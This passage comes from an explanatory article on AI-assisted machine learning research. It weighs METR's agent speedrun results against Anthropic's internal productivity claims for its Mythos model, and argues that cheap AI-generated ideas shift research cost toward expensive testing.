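AI companies report much larger effects internally. METR cites Anthropic's report that its Mythos model led staff to add eight times as many lines of code to shared projects, and that staff estimated a productivity gain of around four times. When Anthropic asked 18 people whether Mythos could replace an entry-level researcher with three months of work on the tools around it, four said yes.

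These figures are consistent with METR's results because they measure people working with AI, whereas METR's agents worked alone. METR expects people and AI together to outperform either alone, at least when people choose well what to delegate, though it also cites evidence that people sometimes do worse with AI help. METR also tested no model newer than Opus 4.8, and Prime Intellect's table suggests that newer models are considerably better.

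Still, writing code faster speeds up research only in proportion to the time people spend writing code. If coding takes half of a researcher's week and becomes eight times as fast, the whole job becomes about 1.8 times as fast. For the same coding speedup to make the whole job four times as fast, coding would have to take 86 percent of the researcher's time. The two speedrun contributors whom METR interviewed spent most of their time on ideas that failed. A fourfold gain is possible if AI also shortens the thinking, reading and analysis, but staff estimates do not measure how much faster experiments produce useful results. The agent runs measure results directly, and they show real but modest gains so far.

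### Where the cost goes when proposals are cheap

Cheap proposals do shift the cost to testing. Compute was less than 5 percent of the cost of a record for the human contributor with 18 speedrun records, but experiments were most of the cost for METR's agents, even though a single run costs well under a dollar. Part of that cost was waste, since the agents had 32 chips available throughout and probably ran more experiments than they needed.

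The agents stopped improving even though they had chips to spare, and they kept trying settings that no longer helped. At the scale of the speedrun, good ideas remained scarce even when mediocre ones took almost no effort to try.

For larger models, testing an idea costs far more than generating it. Generating an idea for $0.19 costs about half as much as one speedrun run, but a run at 1.2 billion parameters costs about 1,400 times as much as the idea, and a run the size of Moonlight costs nearly a million times as much. By Weitzman's rule for costly search, a laboratory should keep trying ideas while the expected gain exceeds the cost of a test, and free proposals hardly change that cost. A laboratory that can afford 16 full-size runs a year gains nothing from a thousand more candidates unless it has a way to choose among them.

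Agents could help most with the work of running careful small tests. An agent could work overnight through the 256 combinations of settings that Lourie and colleagues needed at each size, and do the same for the baseline. It would need supervision. In May, Prime Intellect saw its agents test new optimizers without first adjusting the learning rate, and thought this had probably made them abandon some promising directions too early.

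Agents could also do much of the work of adapting and tuning neglected old methods, which is the largest part of giving them a fair trial. But someone has to check that the code implements the idea, or researchers may attribute a success or failure to a method that nobody tried.
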